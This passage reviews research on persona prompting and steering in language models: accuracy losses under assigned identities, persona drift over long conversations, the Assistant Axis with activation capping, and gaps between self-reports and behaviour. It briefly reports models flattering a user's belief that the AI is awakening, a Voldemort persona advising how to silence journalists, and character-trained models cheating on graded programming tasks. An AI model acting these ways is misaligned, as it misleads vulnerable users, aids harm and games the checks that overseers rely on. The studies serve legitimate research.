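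Gupta and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem support this explanation. Telling the model not to refuse or not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect, but replacing "a physically disabled person" with "a physically disabled historian" for history questions greatly reduced the gap. A developer can supply this missing information only if they know the subject in advance.

GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable of the four models, was the least affected. Gupta and colleagues still found a significant drop on at least one dataset for 42% of the identities, but chance alone could produce a similar figure. If each of 24 independent datasets had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, almost half of the identities would have at least one. The Trump supporter also scored 15% below the Obama supporter on some datasets, which is better evidence that some of the problem remained.

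### Do newer models do this too?

Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B as agents, which carry out a task in several steps. The tasks were playing a card game, doing chores in a simulated home, shopping online, operating a computer and querying a database. The largest changes were in the card game:

| Race or origin in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
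| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No role | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The score fell in 17 of the 18 cases, by as much as 26 points. Nothing about a person's race should make an agent worse at cards, so the drop is an error. Cao and colleagues attribute it to stereotypes, but the pattern doesn't fit any stereotype well, since "White" has the worst score on Qwen3 and the best on DeepSeek.

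The extra text in the prompt may explain some of the fall. The user assigned each role in a short opening exchange, and the assistant cheerfully offered to answer questions. The baseline had no such exchange, so the comparison can't separate the effect of race from that of the extra text. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing the role of "a human", which scored about the same as no role.

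Results on the other tasks were mixed. Database scores changed by less than three points. DeepSeek did four to six points better at household chores with five of the six labels. The household scores move in steps of two points, which suggests there were only 50 tasks, so a gain of six points would be three more successes.

Demographic roles seem to have little effect on how newer models judge whether a post is hate speech. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) compared using no persona with using the best-performing combination of race, gender and age. In one comparison, Qwen3-32B was right 75.5% of the time with the best persona and 76.6% without one. Since these are the best personas, others could have done worse.

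Newer models therefore still react to irrelevant identities, but they show little sign of the large, stereotyped losses that Gupta and colleagues found in ChatGPT-3.5. None of the newer studies repeats that study's questions on a current frontier model, which would be the obvious way to check whether those losses persist.

### Missing the target and changing something else

Models can also change properties of the text that nobody asked them to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested this by having models rewrite texts to target levels of measurable attributes, including reading difficulty and formality. It distinguishes miscalibration, where the model changes the requested attribute too much or too little, from side effects, where it makes changes the request didn't call for.

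Here is an invented example in which a user asks for an easier text and wants its formality to stay the same. Both attributes are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Original | Requested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading difficulty | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Formality | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Difficulty fell by 0.3 when it should have fallen by 0.4, so the miscalibration is a shortfall of one quarter. Formality also fell by 0.4, which is a side effect.

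On a graph with one attribute on each axis, the requested change lies along the difficulty axis, and the change in formality is at right angles to it. The total distance moved is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the change in formality is 0.4, or 80% of the total. The study calls this kind of measure orthogonality. It is 0 when the text moves only in the requested direction and 1 when none of the movement is in that direction.

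Miscalibration decreased within families of models, but side effects were severe in every model, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which were among the largest tested. Orthogonality was skewed towards 1. Measuring only the requested attribute would have shown the improvement but not the side effects.

Some side effects are reasonable interpretations of the request. Easy texts are often informal, so a user who asks only for something easier to read may be happy with a chattier version. But most of the side effects look like errors. If they came mainly from vague requests, a more precise prompt should fix them. The study tried adding detailed instructions, target levels on a scale from 1 to 10, and negative prompting (usually telling the model what to avoid), but these brought only minor improvements.

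Side effects are harder to define for a role than for a rewriting request. "You are a children's author" implies short sentences, a friendly tone and perhaps a talking animal. A researcher would have to decide which of these belong to the role before counting any of them as a side effect.

### Steered answers and steered graders

Activation steering doesn't avoid these problems. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used persona vectors to steer three models towards seven traits, including humour, optimism and evil, while the models answered school questions in science and English. They also steered the models towards the opposite of each trait, such as seriousness instead of humour. GPT-5.2 marked the answers, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

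Steering towards humour lowered the average mark of Qwen3-4B by 0.42, and steering towards evil lowered that of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 0.44. Qwen3-32B barely changed, and none of its differences were significant. All three models had the same steering coefficient, but the vectors weren't adjusted to a common length, so the steering could have been stronger in one model than in another.

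Qwen3-4B did worse when steered towards each trait and also when steered towards its opposite, and "serious" and "factual" were among the most harmful directions. A factual style should help with a science question, so much of the loss must come from damage to the model's processing rather than from expected effects of the trait, such as jokes that might take up space in a humorous answer. The faulty answers contained invented evidence, contradictions and leaked planning notes.

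Performance dropped much more on English questions than on science questions. On Qwen3-4B, the average change was 0.26 in English and 0.07 in science. Wu and Henriksson think this is because an essay about literature leaves the model more freedom to choose evidence and arguments than a science question about cell membranes, which has a narrow set of acceptable answers.

The researchers then used the steered models as graders. Graders steered towards evil or rudeness gave lower marks, and those steered towards goodness or optimism gave higher ones. Marks from the two Qwen models shifted by at most 0.03, but steering gpt-oss-20b away from evil raised its average mark by 0.23, almost a quarter of the scale. Leniency is a natural reading of optimism and might be welcome when a tutor is encouraging a student, but it is an error in grading because the rubric defines what each mark means and the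 student's answer hasn't changed.

Wu and Henriksson didn't test role instructions, so their study can't show whether "You are an optimistic teacher" would distort marks less than a vector does. In Bao and colleagues' maths test, an irrelevant prompt did far less damage than a conventional vector, but that test didn't involve grading. Wu and Henriksson recommend testing each steered grader on answers people have already marked, and adjusting or rejecting it if its average is too far from the unsteered model's. The same check would work for a grader with a role instruction.

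## Whether a persona lasts through a long conversation

Most of the experiments described so far scored single answers, but a tutoring or companion chatbot may exchange dozens of messages with the same user. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for two changes that can happen over such a conversation. An assigned persona can fade as the role instruction loses its effect, so that a chatbot told to talk like a pirate sounds like the default assistant after ten questions about tax. The default assistant can also slip into a character nobody assigned, for example by declaring its love for a lonely user, which is a failure of post-training rather than of a role instruction.

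### An early test of fading

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, with each copy sending one message per round. One copy played the user and the other was under test. Each had its own system prompt from a set of 100. Some of these prompts assigned a character, while others set a language, an answer format or a fact to remember.

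Afterwards, the researchers returned to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, and had the model answer again. For a model told "Always reply in French", the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. Every prompt had a program like this, so the researchers didn't need a judge model.

Li and colleagues ran 200 conversations between two copies of Llama-2-Chat-70B, each with its own system prompt. As a conversation went on, each copy gradually stopped following its prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, although it had seen only the messages written under them. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score for following its prompt still fell by about 10%. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a partner that had no instructions, and concluded that the partner's instructions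 weren't the cause of the drift.

### Attention decay

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to its system prompt was weakening. They measured the share of an attention head's total weight that goes to the system prompt. In one head of Llama-2-7B, this share stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer but dropped sharply from one round to the next. They call this drop attention decay.

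Simple dilution would not produce these steps. If a head spread its attention evenly, π would shrink with every new token, including the model's own. Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the vectors for the tokens the model writes stay within a narrow region set by the system prompt. A user's tokens can lie outside this region, and each one that does widens it.

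Their remedy, split-softmax, raises π to a power k between 0 and 1 and rescales the other weights so that the total is still 1. If π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the new share is √0.04 = 0.2. The weight on each token of the system prompt becomes five times as large, and the weight on every other token falls by about a sixth.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed attention decay and drift occurring together, which doesn't establish that one causes the other. Split-softmax made Llama-2-Chat-70B follow its prompt better, but extra attention to an instruction might help even if something other than attention decay had weakened the instruction's effect.

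They compared split-softmax with two other remedies, at settings that lowered the model's MMLU score by about the same amount. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better later. The third remedy, nearly the same as Dong and colleagues' amplification, was very effective in the first round but much less so in later ones. This makes sense if the prompt's own effect shrinks over the conversation and leaves less to amplify.

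### A hundred rounds with newer models

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models in conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot use. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron. They played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat.

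In half of the dialogues, the user interviewed the character, asking about its favourite book, for example. In the other half, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so the model had no second chatbot to imitate. They cut each dialogue off at different points and asked the same test questions after each portion, to separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of the latest question.

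The personas faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user asked for help with tasks. A judge model gave lower ratings for the character's knowledge, style and consistency as the dialogues went on. On a personality questionnaire, the models moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the end, there were also 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguished a model with the persona from the same model without it, such as "Gaston" together with "fights". Even the longest dialogue fitted easily into the context, so the models still had the system prompt.

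Personas faded less in larger models, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones. Some characters partly survived. After 102 rounds of interview questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still playing the film character Juno MacGuff. It replied that it was "not some Disney character's personal assistant" when asked for Minnie Mouse's address.

Fading can improve some answers. At the start of the interviews, the models were worse at following general instructions and more likely to comply with harmful requests when they had a persona than when they didn't. Both gaps narrowed during the interviews. But fading is still a problem for a developer whose tutor is supposed to ask probing questions, because the tutor may gradually start giving students the answers.

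Attention decay could explain these results, but they could also arise because one reply in the default assistant's style makes the next more likely to have it too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't measure attention, and their results fit either explanation. Chu and colleagues describe the same reversion with personas supplied as fixed vectors rather than ordinary text, and attribute it partly to the greater influence of recent tokens.

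### Does repeating the instruction help?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, all four models rated the student on 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, so the highest possible total was 54.

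The researchers tried a two-sentence reminder to stay in character and a full repetition of the persona. They gave these either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its first value. In a further condition, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a correction to suit the situation. It might tell the student to show more restlessness, for example. There were 200 conversations for each row of the table:

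| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

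Repeating the instruction helps, but the persona still loses about half of its initial strength. The percentages also leave out the early part of the conversation. Without a remedy, the score fell by about 2.4 points per rating after the second rating, for a total of about 12 points. The other 8 points of the 20-point drop must have come before the second rating, when no reminder had yet been given.

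Reminders had a brief effect, partly because the researchers removed each one from the context after one reply. With the fixed schedule, the score hardly changed over stretches that contained a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches that didn't. But giving five reminders instead of three only slightly reduced the total decline. A reminder that stays in the context might work better, but Leins and colleagues didn't test one.

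The 87% figure for specific corrections is probably too favourable. The model writing the corrections was given the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so its corrections could address exactly those symptoms. In addition, the target was the student's first score, which might not have matched the intended persona.

Some of the decline may be realistic rather than a fading of the persona. Someone with ADHD doesn't display every symptom in every four messages, and might mention fewer after telling the main stories of the day. The study has no ratings of real students' conversations to compare with. Even so, the remedies produced different results in conversations that were otherwise alike, which shows that the prompt matters.

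People who can change a model's weights can train it instead of using reminders. Leins and colleagues cite work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who reduced inconsistency by more than 55% using reinforcement learning on whole conversations.

### The Assistant Axis

To study how models slip out of the default assistant persona, Lu and colleagues used role prompts to build a measure of how close a model is to it. They listed 275 characters, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts for each. Three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character. Different characters would answer these questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

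The researchers made a vector for each character from the answers in which the model took on the role, much as Chen and colleagues made persona vectors. They then found the direction in which these vectors differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the other main directions.

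The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction:

v = mean(h | default assistant) − mean(character vectors)

If v has length 1, the product h·v gives the position of an activation h along the axis. A high value means the model is close to the default assistant.

Lu and colleagues checked that the axis affects behaviour by steering along it. They told Qwen, "You are a secretary who manages the administrative backbone of correspondence workflows", and asked for its name. Without steering, it said it was Qwen, a language model developed by Tongyi Lab. When they steered it away from the assistant, it said its name was Evelyn Carter and asked, "How may I assist you this day?"

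As with the lawyer role, the prompt alone had led the model to take on the job but not the identity. A developer may prefer that, since a chatbot that handles letters doesn't need a human name. Steering did more than strengthen the prompt, because at higher strengths it often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style whatever their role.

### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with no system prompt, up to 15 turns each, and another model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with coding, and mostly did so for writing. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

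In one of the longer case studies, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up. Qwen answered cautiously at first, but its position on the axis fell as the user kept pushing back. Later, after the user had mentioned worried relatives, Qwen wrote, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and not on where the model was before, so "drift" may be less gradual than the word suggests. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next answer, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous answer. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular author's voice, and demands that the model describe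 its own experience moved it away.

The users were simulated, and the models were neither the largest available nor trained to reason before answering. It is therefore unclear how far current frontier models would drift from their personas in the same conversations.

### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping, which sets a minimum position τ on the axis:

h_new = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

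Suppose τ is 5. If an activation's position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If its position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation about Qwen waking up with the same user messages, the capped model stayed measured and didn't encourage the user's beliefs. Its responses improved in the other case studies too. But these are a handful of selected conversations, and the main figures come from prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers to those prompts by nearly 60%, while Anthropic puts it at roughly 50% in its summary of the research.

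Capping left scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence about the same, and a few improved slightly. However, Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the layers and the value of τ, so these results are probably optimistic. They also set τ near the default assistant's average position, so many of its ordinary answers must fall below the limit and be changed.

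Capping has a more important drawback for anyone using role instructions, because it holds the model near the default assistant. A ghost or a jester belongs at the other end of the axis, so the cap could weaken such a persona. The benchmarks didn't test this because they didn't include harmless role-play. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula turns the lower limit into an upper one, which might keep a model in a role, but Lu and colleagues didn't try it for that purpose.

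### Which way does a model drift?

These findings seem to conflict. Assigned personas fade towards the default assistant, as if it were the model's most stable character, yet the default assistant slips into other characters during an emotional conversation. The conflict is easy to miss in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), which calls both effects persona drift and argues that a model left without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most.

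The subject of the conversation explains much of the conflict. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded fastest when the user asked for help with tasks, and Lu and colleagues found that such requests kept models closest to the assistant. Practical requests move a model towards the assistant, and personal or philosophical ones move it away, whether or not it has been given a persona. Role instructions and post-training both influence how a model behaves at the start of a conversation, but neither firmly keeps it behaving that way once the user's messages call for something else.

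The two lines of evidence still conflict on how much the earlier conversation matters. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked the same questions about each character after dialogues of different lengths, and the answers got worse as the dialogues got longer. So for assigned personas, the length of the conversation has an effect beyond that of the latest message. Lu and colleagues' conversations can't rule out a similar effect on the default assistant, because the users' messages changed as the conversations went on.

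The simulated students with ADHD don't fit the pattern neatly either. Their symptoms faded even though they were having a personal chat with a sympathetic friend, which should have kept the model away from its default assistant persona. The model may have kept playing students who became calmer and more organised. Symptom ratings can't distinguish this from a return to the default assistant, but tracking the model's position on the Assistant Axis during the same conversations could.

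## Personas that describe themselves one way and act another

A persona can also be inconsistent because the model describes itself one way and acts another. A chatbot told to act as a careful financial adviser might rate itself as very cautious on a questionnaire and then recommend a reckless investment. Such ratings, which psychologists call self-reports, are easy to collect, so a developer may be tempted to use them to check whether a role instruction has worked.

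Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 models, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in two questionnaires written for people, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). They then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy.

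Before adding any personas, Han and colleagues tested whether a model's questionnaire scores predicted its behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists find in people, about what chance would produce.

### What the persona instructions changed

Han and colleagues then tested an agreeable persona, with instructions such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and a self-regulated one, described as "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented". They phrased each persona in three ways and compared it with neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant".

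With the agreeable persona, the model answered yes or no to a set of moral dilemmas, then saw each dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophancy. With the self-regulated persona, the model played a card game in which it chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. It won points for each good card, but a bad card lost it points and ended the game.

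The researchers measured how well each score revealed whether the persona was in the prompt. Their regression gives a coefficient β, and a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β. These are the approximate multipliers across the three phrasings:

| Persona | Self-report | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeable | 37 to 81 (agreeableness) | 0.95 to 1.4 (switching sides) |
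| Self-regulated | 9 to 18 (self-regulation) | 0.87 to 1.2 (cards turned over) |

A multiplier of 1 means that the score gives no information about the persona. The personas were therefore easy to identify from the questionnaires but barely identifiable from behaviour. The effect on switching sides was statistically significant with at least one phrasing, so the agreeable persona may have changed behaviour slightly.

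The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the self-report regressions used six trait scores at once and the behaviour regressions used only one. The multipliers also don't show how many cards or rating points the answers changed by.

### Did the tasks test the right traits?

The card game is a questionable test of self-regulation. The model is instructed to maximise its points, and a disciplined, goal-oriented player would work out the best number of cards to turn over instead of just turning over fewer. Suppose 31 cards add 10 points each and one subtracts 105. After 20 good cards, 11 good ones and the bad one remain, so turning over another gains 5/12 of a point on average. After 21, turning over another loses points on average. A cautious player and a bold one would therefore both do best to stop at 21 cards, if they only want the highest expected score.

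Han and colleagues chose the game because people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. But none of the instructions told the model to be cautious, so the result doesn't show that a cautious persona would gamble. The moral dilemmas have a similar weakness, since a supportive and compassionate person can disagree with someone about ethics.

Human self-reports are also imperfect predictors of behaviour. In people, the correlation between a broad personality trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). This makes the weak links between traits and tasks less surprising, but it explains the persona results less well, because the personas changed the self-reports so much. If an instruction raised a trait by three standard deviations and the human correlation of 0.20 carried over, the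 behaviour should change by about 0.6 standard deviations.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

In this follow-up study, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced general statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with statements about the task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions of this kind have a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour. The researchers tested 11 models, either giving the questions and the task in one conversation or putting them in separate ones. They also repeated the separate conversations with 30 varied personas. These are the average correlations between self-report and behaviour:

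| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | little change |

Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour even in the same conversation, with correlations of at most 0.07. The specific questions predicted it much better there, but for sycophancy this was because models tended to adopt the policy they had just been rating. When the questions were asked in a separate conversation, the models described themselves much as before but behaved differently.

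Personas made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they didn't make any model's behaviour match its self-reports. However, these personas were general character descriptions, not instructions to be honest or careful, so the experiment doesn't test how much a direct instruction would change behaviour.

### Do questionnaires measure anything stable?

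A questionnaire score may reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers. To detect this, psychologists include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be the average rating for statements that describe an anxious person and R the average for statements that describe a calm one. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the habit as follows:

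trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A respondent who gives 4 to the anxious statements and 2 to the calm ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A respondent who gives 4 to both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1, but would look anxious on a questionnaire with only anxious statements.

Meyer and colleagues found that this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation among 56 models on the Big Five, compared with 9% to 16% among people. Tasks can have the same problem, since a model that favours option B will look like a risk-taker if the risky choice is always B.

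These results give strong reason to distrust personality profiles of models in their default state, but they explain less of what happened when Han and colleagues added personas. The self-regulated persona raised conscientiousness while lowering openness and agreeableness. A general preference for high numbers would not easily produce that pattern, so the models probably responded to the meaning of the statements.

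Human personality may be the wrong thing to ask models about. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared models' test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers did not fully meet any of them. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questions about habits that chatbots do have, such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The models also replied to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies.

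The self-reports were stable, but their average correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was the main exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but even that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models. So the gap between self-report and behaviour doesn't depend on using questionnaires written for people. Contreras tested models without personas, so the results don't show whether a role instruction can change behaviour.

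### Personascope

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, tested this more directly by measuring a persona's identity and behaviour separately. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. They used 30 test items to produce two scores from 0 to 1, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

*Persona-adoption depth* measures whether the model identifies as the character, denies being an AI, and stays in character under pressure. In one item, the user asks the model to drop any character and say who it really is. *Value drift* measures how far the persona changes the model's behaviour, mainly towards harm. It covers answers to dangerous requests and to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. One item tests whether a character like Voldemort insists that it has unlimited knowledge of the programming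 language Python.

The researchers created the personas with a system prompt, with biographical examples in the context, or by fine-tuning. In some versions, the examples or the training linked the persona to a pair of tags, so that it was meant to appear only when the tags did. They mention activation steering as another way to create a persona but didn't test it. These are the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort:

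| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, without tags | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt: "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All of these versions could sound like Voldemort when asked who they were, but they acted differently. When a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with examples refused, while the version with the two-sentence prompt advised turning the public against the journalists.

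The two-sentence prompt also told the model to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer every question in character. Without those instructions, the model still mostly identified as Voldemort, but value drift fell by almost three quarters. Three other wordings that told the model to stay in character had drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. A role instruction alone can therefore change how a model identifies itself much more than how it behaves.

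The effect of the same prompt also varied between models. Under system prompts for Voldemort, Llama's adoption depth was 0.96 and Claude's was 0.35. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training makes Claude resist such personas, but they could not test this.

Value drift is a poor measure for harmless personas. Curie's drift was close to zero even when the model adopted her identity deeply, but five of the score's six parts measure refusals or harmful values, so a model could score zero whether it acted exactly like a dedicated physicist or nothing like one. Most results also rest on only eight samples per question, and the wording of the questions mattered. Replacing leading questions about Voldemort's knowledge with open ones lowered the share of in-character justifications from 0.94 to 0.55.

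Personascope still contradicts the broadest reading of *The Personality Illusion*, that persona prompts change only what a model writes about itself. The instruction to stay in character can't fully explain the difference, because Han and colleagues also demanded "strict accordance with the nature of this identity" in one of their phrasings. A famous villain like Voldemort implies many specific behaviours that three adjectives don't. The model playing him could also show those behaviours in written answers, whereas Han and colleagues' tasks allowed only a number or a yes or no.

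### Prompted and fine-tuned characters

On GPT-4.1, the two-sentence prompt produced a deeper Voldemort persona than fine-tuning did. A reader of the Personascope post objected that fine-tuned characters were much more robust in *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). That study trained three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) to have 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones.

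Maiya and colleagues described each character in about ten first-person statements. A large model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote answers in character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer these answers to its own. They then trained the smaller model on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

One test of the characters added messages such as "Ignore any notions of role-play and respond in a natural, genuine way". A classifier then predicted the character from the answer. Characters made with system prompts often reverted to the default assistant. Activation steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The fine-tuned characters were the most robust on average.

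A prompted model that drops its role here is arguably following the user's latest instruction, which some developers would want. The classifier also detects the style of an answer, not what the model decided to do. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style.

A judge model rated the fine-tuned characters' answers more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons on Llama and 93% on Qwen, but only 57% on Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also generated the training answers, so it may have favoured answers like its own.

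The two studies differ in too many ways to show which method is better. Personascope used much larger models, which may follow system prompts more reliably. Its fine-tuning seems to have taught mainly biographical facts, while Maiya and colleagues trained their models on thousands of in-character answers.

Fine-tuned characters can behave inconsistently too. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), character training gave gpt-oss-20b the intended preferences, such as liking certain cheeses. The trained models also cheated less on short tasks whose prompts revealed how to exploit the grading, such as writing a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". But on a set of programming tasks, they cheated about as often as the original model.

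*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) comes closest to the example of a cautious persona. It found that training could instil risk aversion, but Gemma improved only after more than about two million training tokens. Neither of these 2026 studies reports how a good role instruction would have done on the same tasks.

### Designing a test of consistency

A test should cover different tasks and repeated runs, as Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens do in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* For a cautious persona, the tasks might include a gamble, a request for investment advice, and a computer job in which the model could delete files without a backup. Researchers should write down what a cautious person would do in each task before running it, because otherwise they could count almost any result as a success.

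Each task also needs a direct instruction for comparison, such as "Turn over as few cards as possible." If the model follows the direct instruction but not "You are cautious", the role instruction is too weak or too vague. If neither changes what the model does, the task can't measure the persona. Han and colleagues report no such comparison, which makes the weak behavioural effects they found harder to interpret.

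Self-reports can remain in the test as a separate score if researchers collect them in a separate conversation. Half the statements should describe the opposite trait, and the risky choice should change position between questions. People should rate at least some of the open-ended answers. In Contreras's study, self-reports of how well models adapt to users correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a developer who relied only on judge models could have wrongly concluded that the self-reports were a good guide to behaviour.
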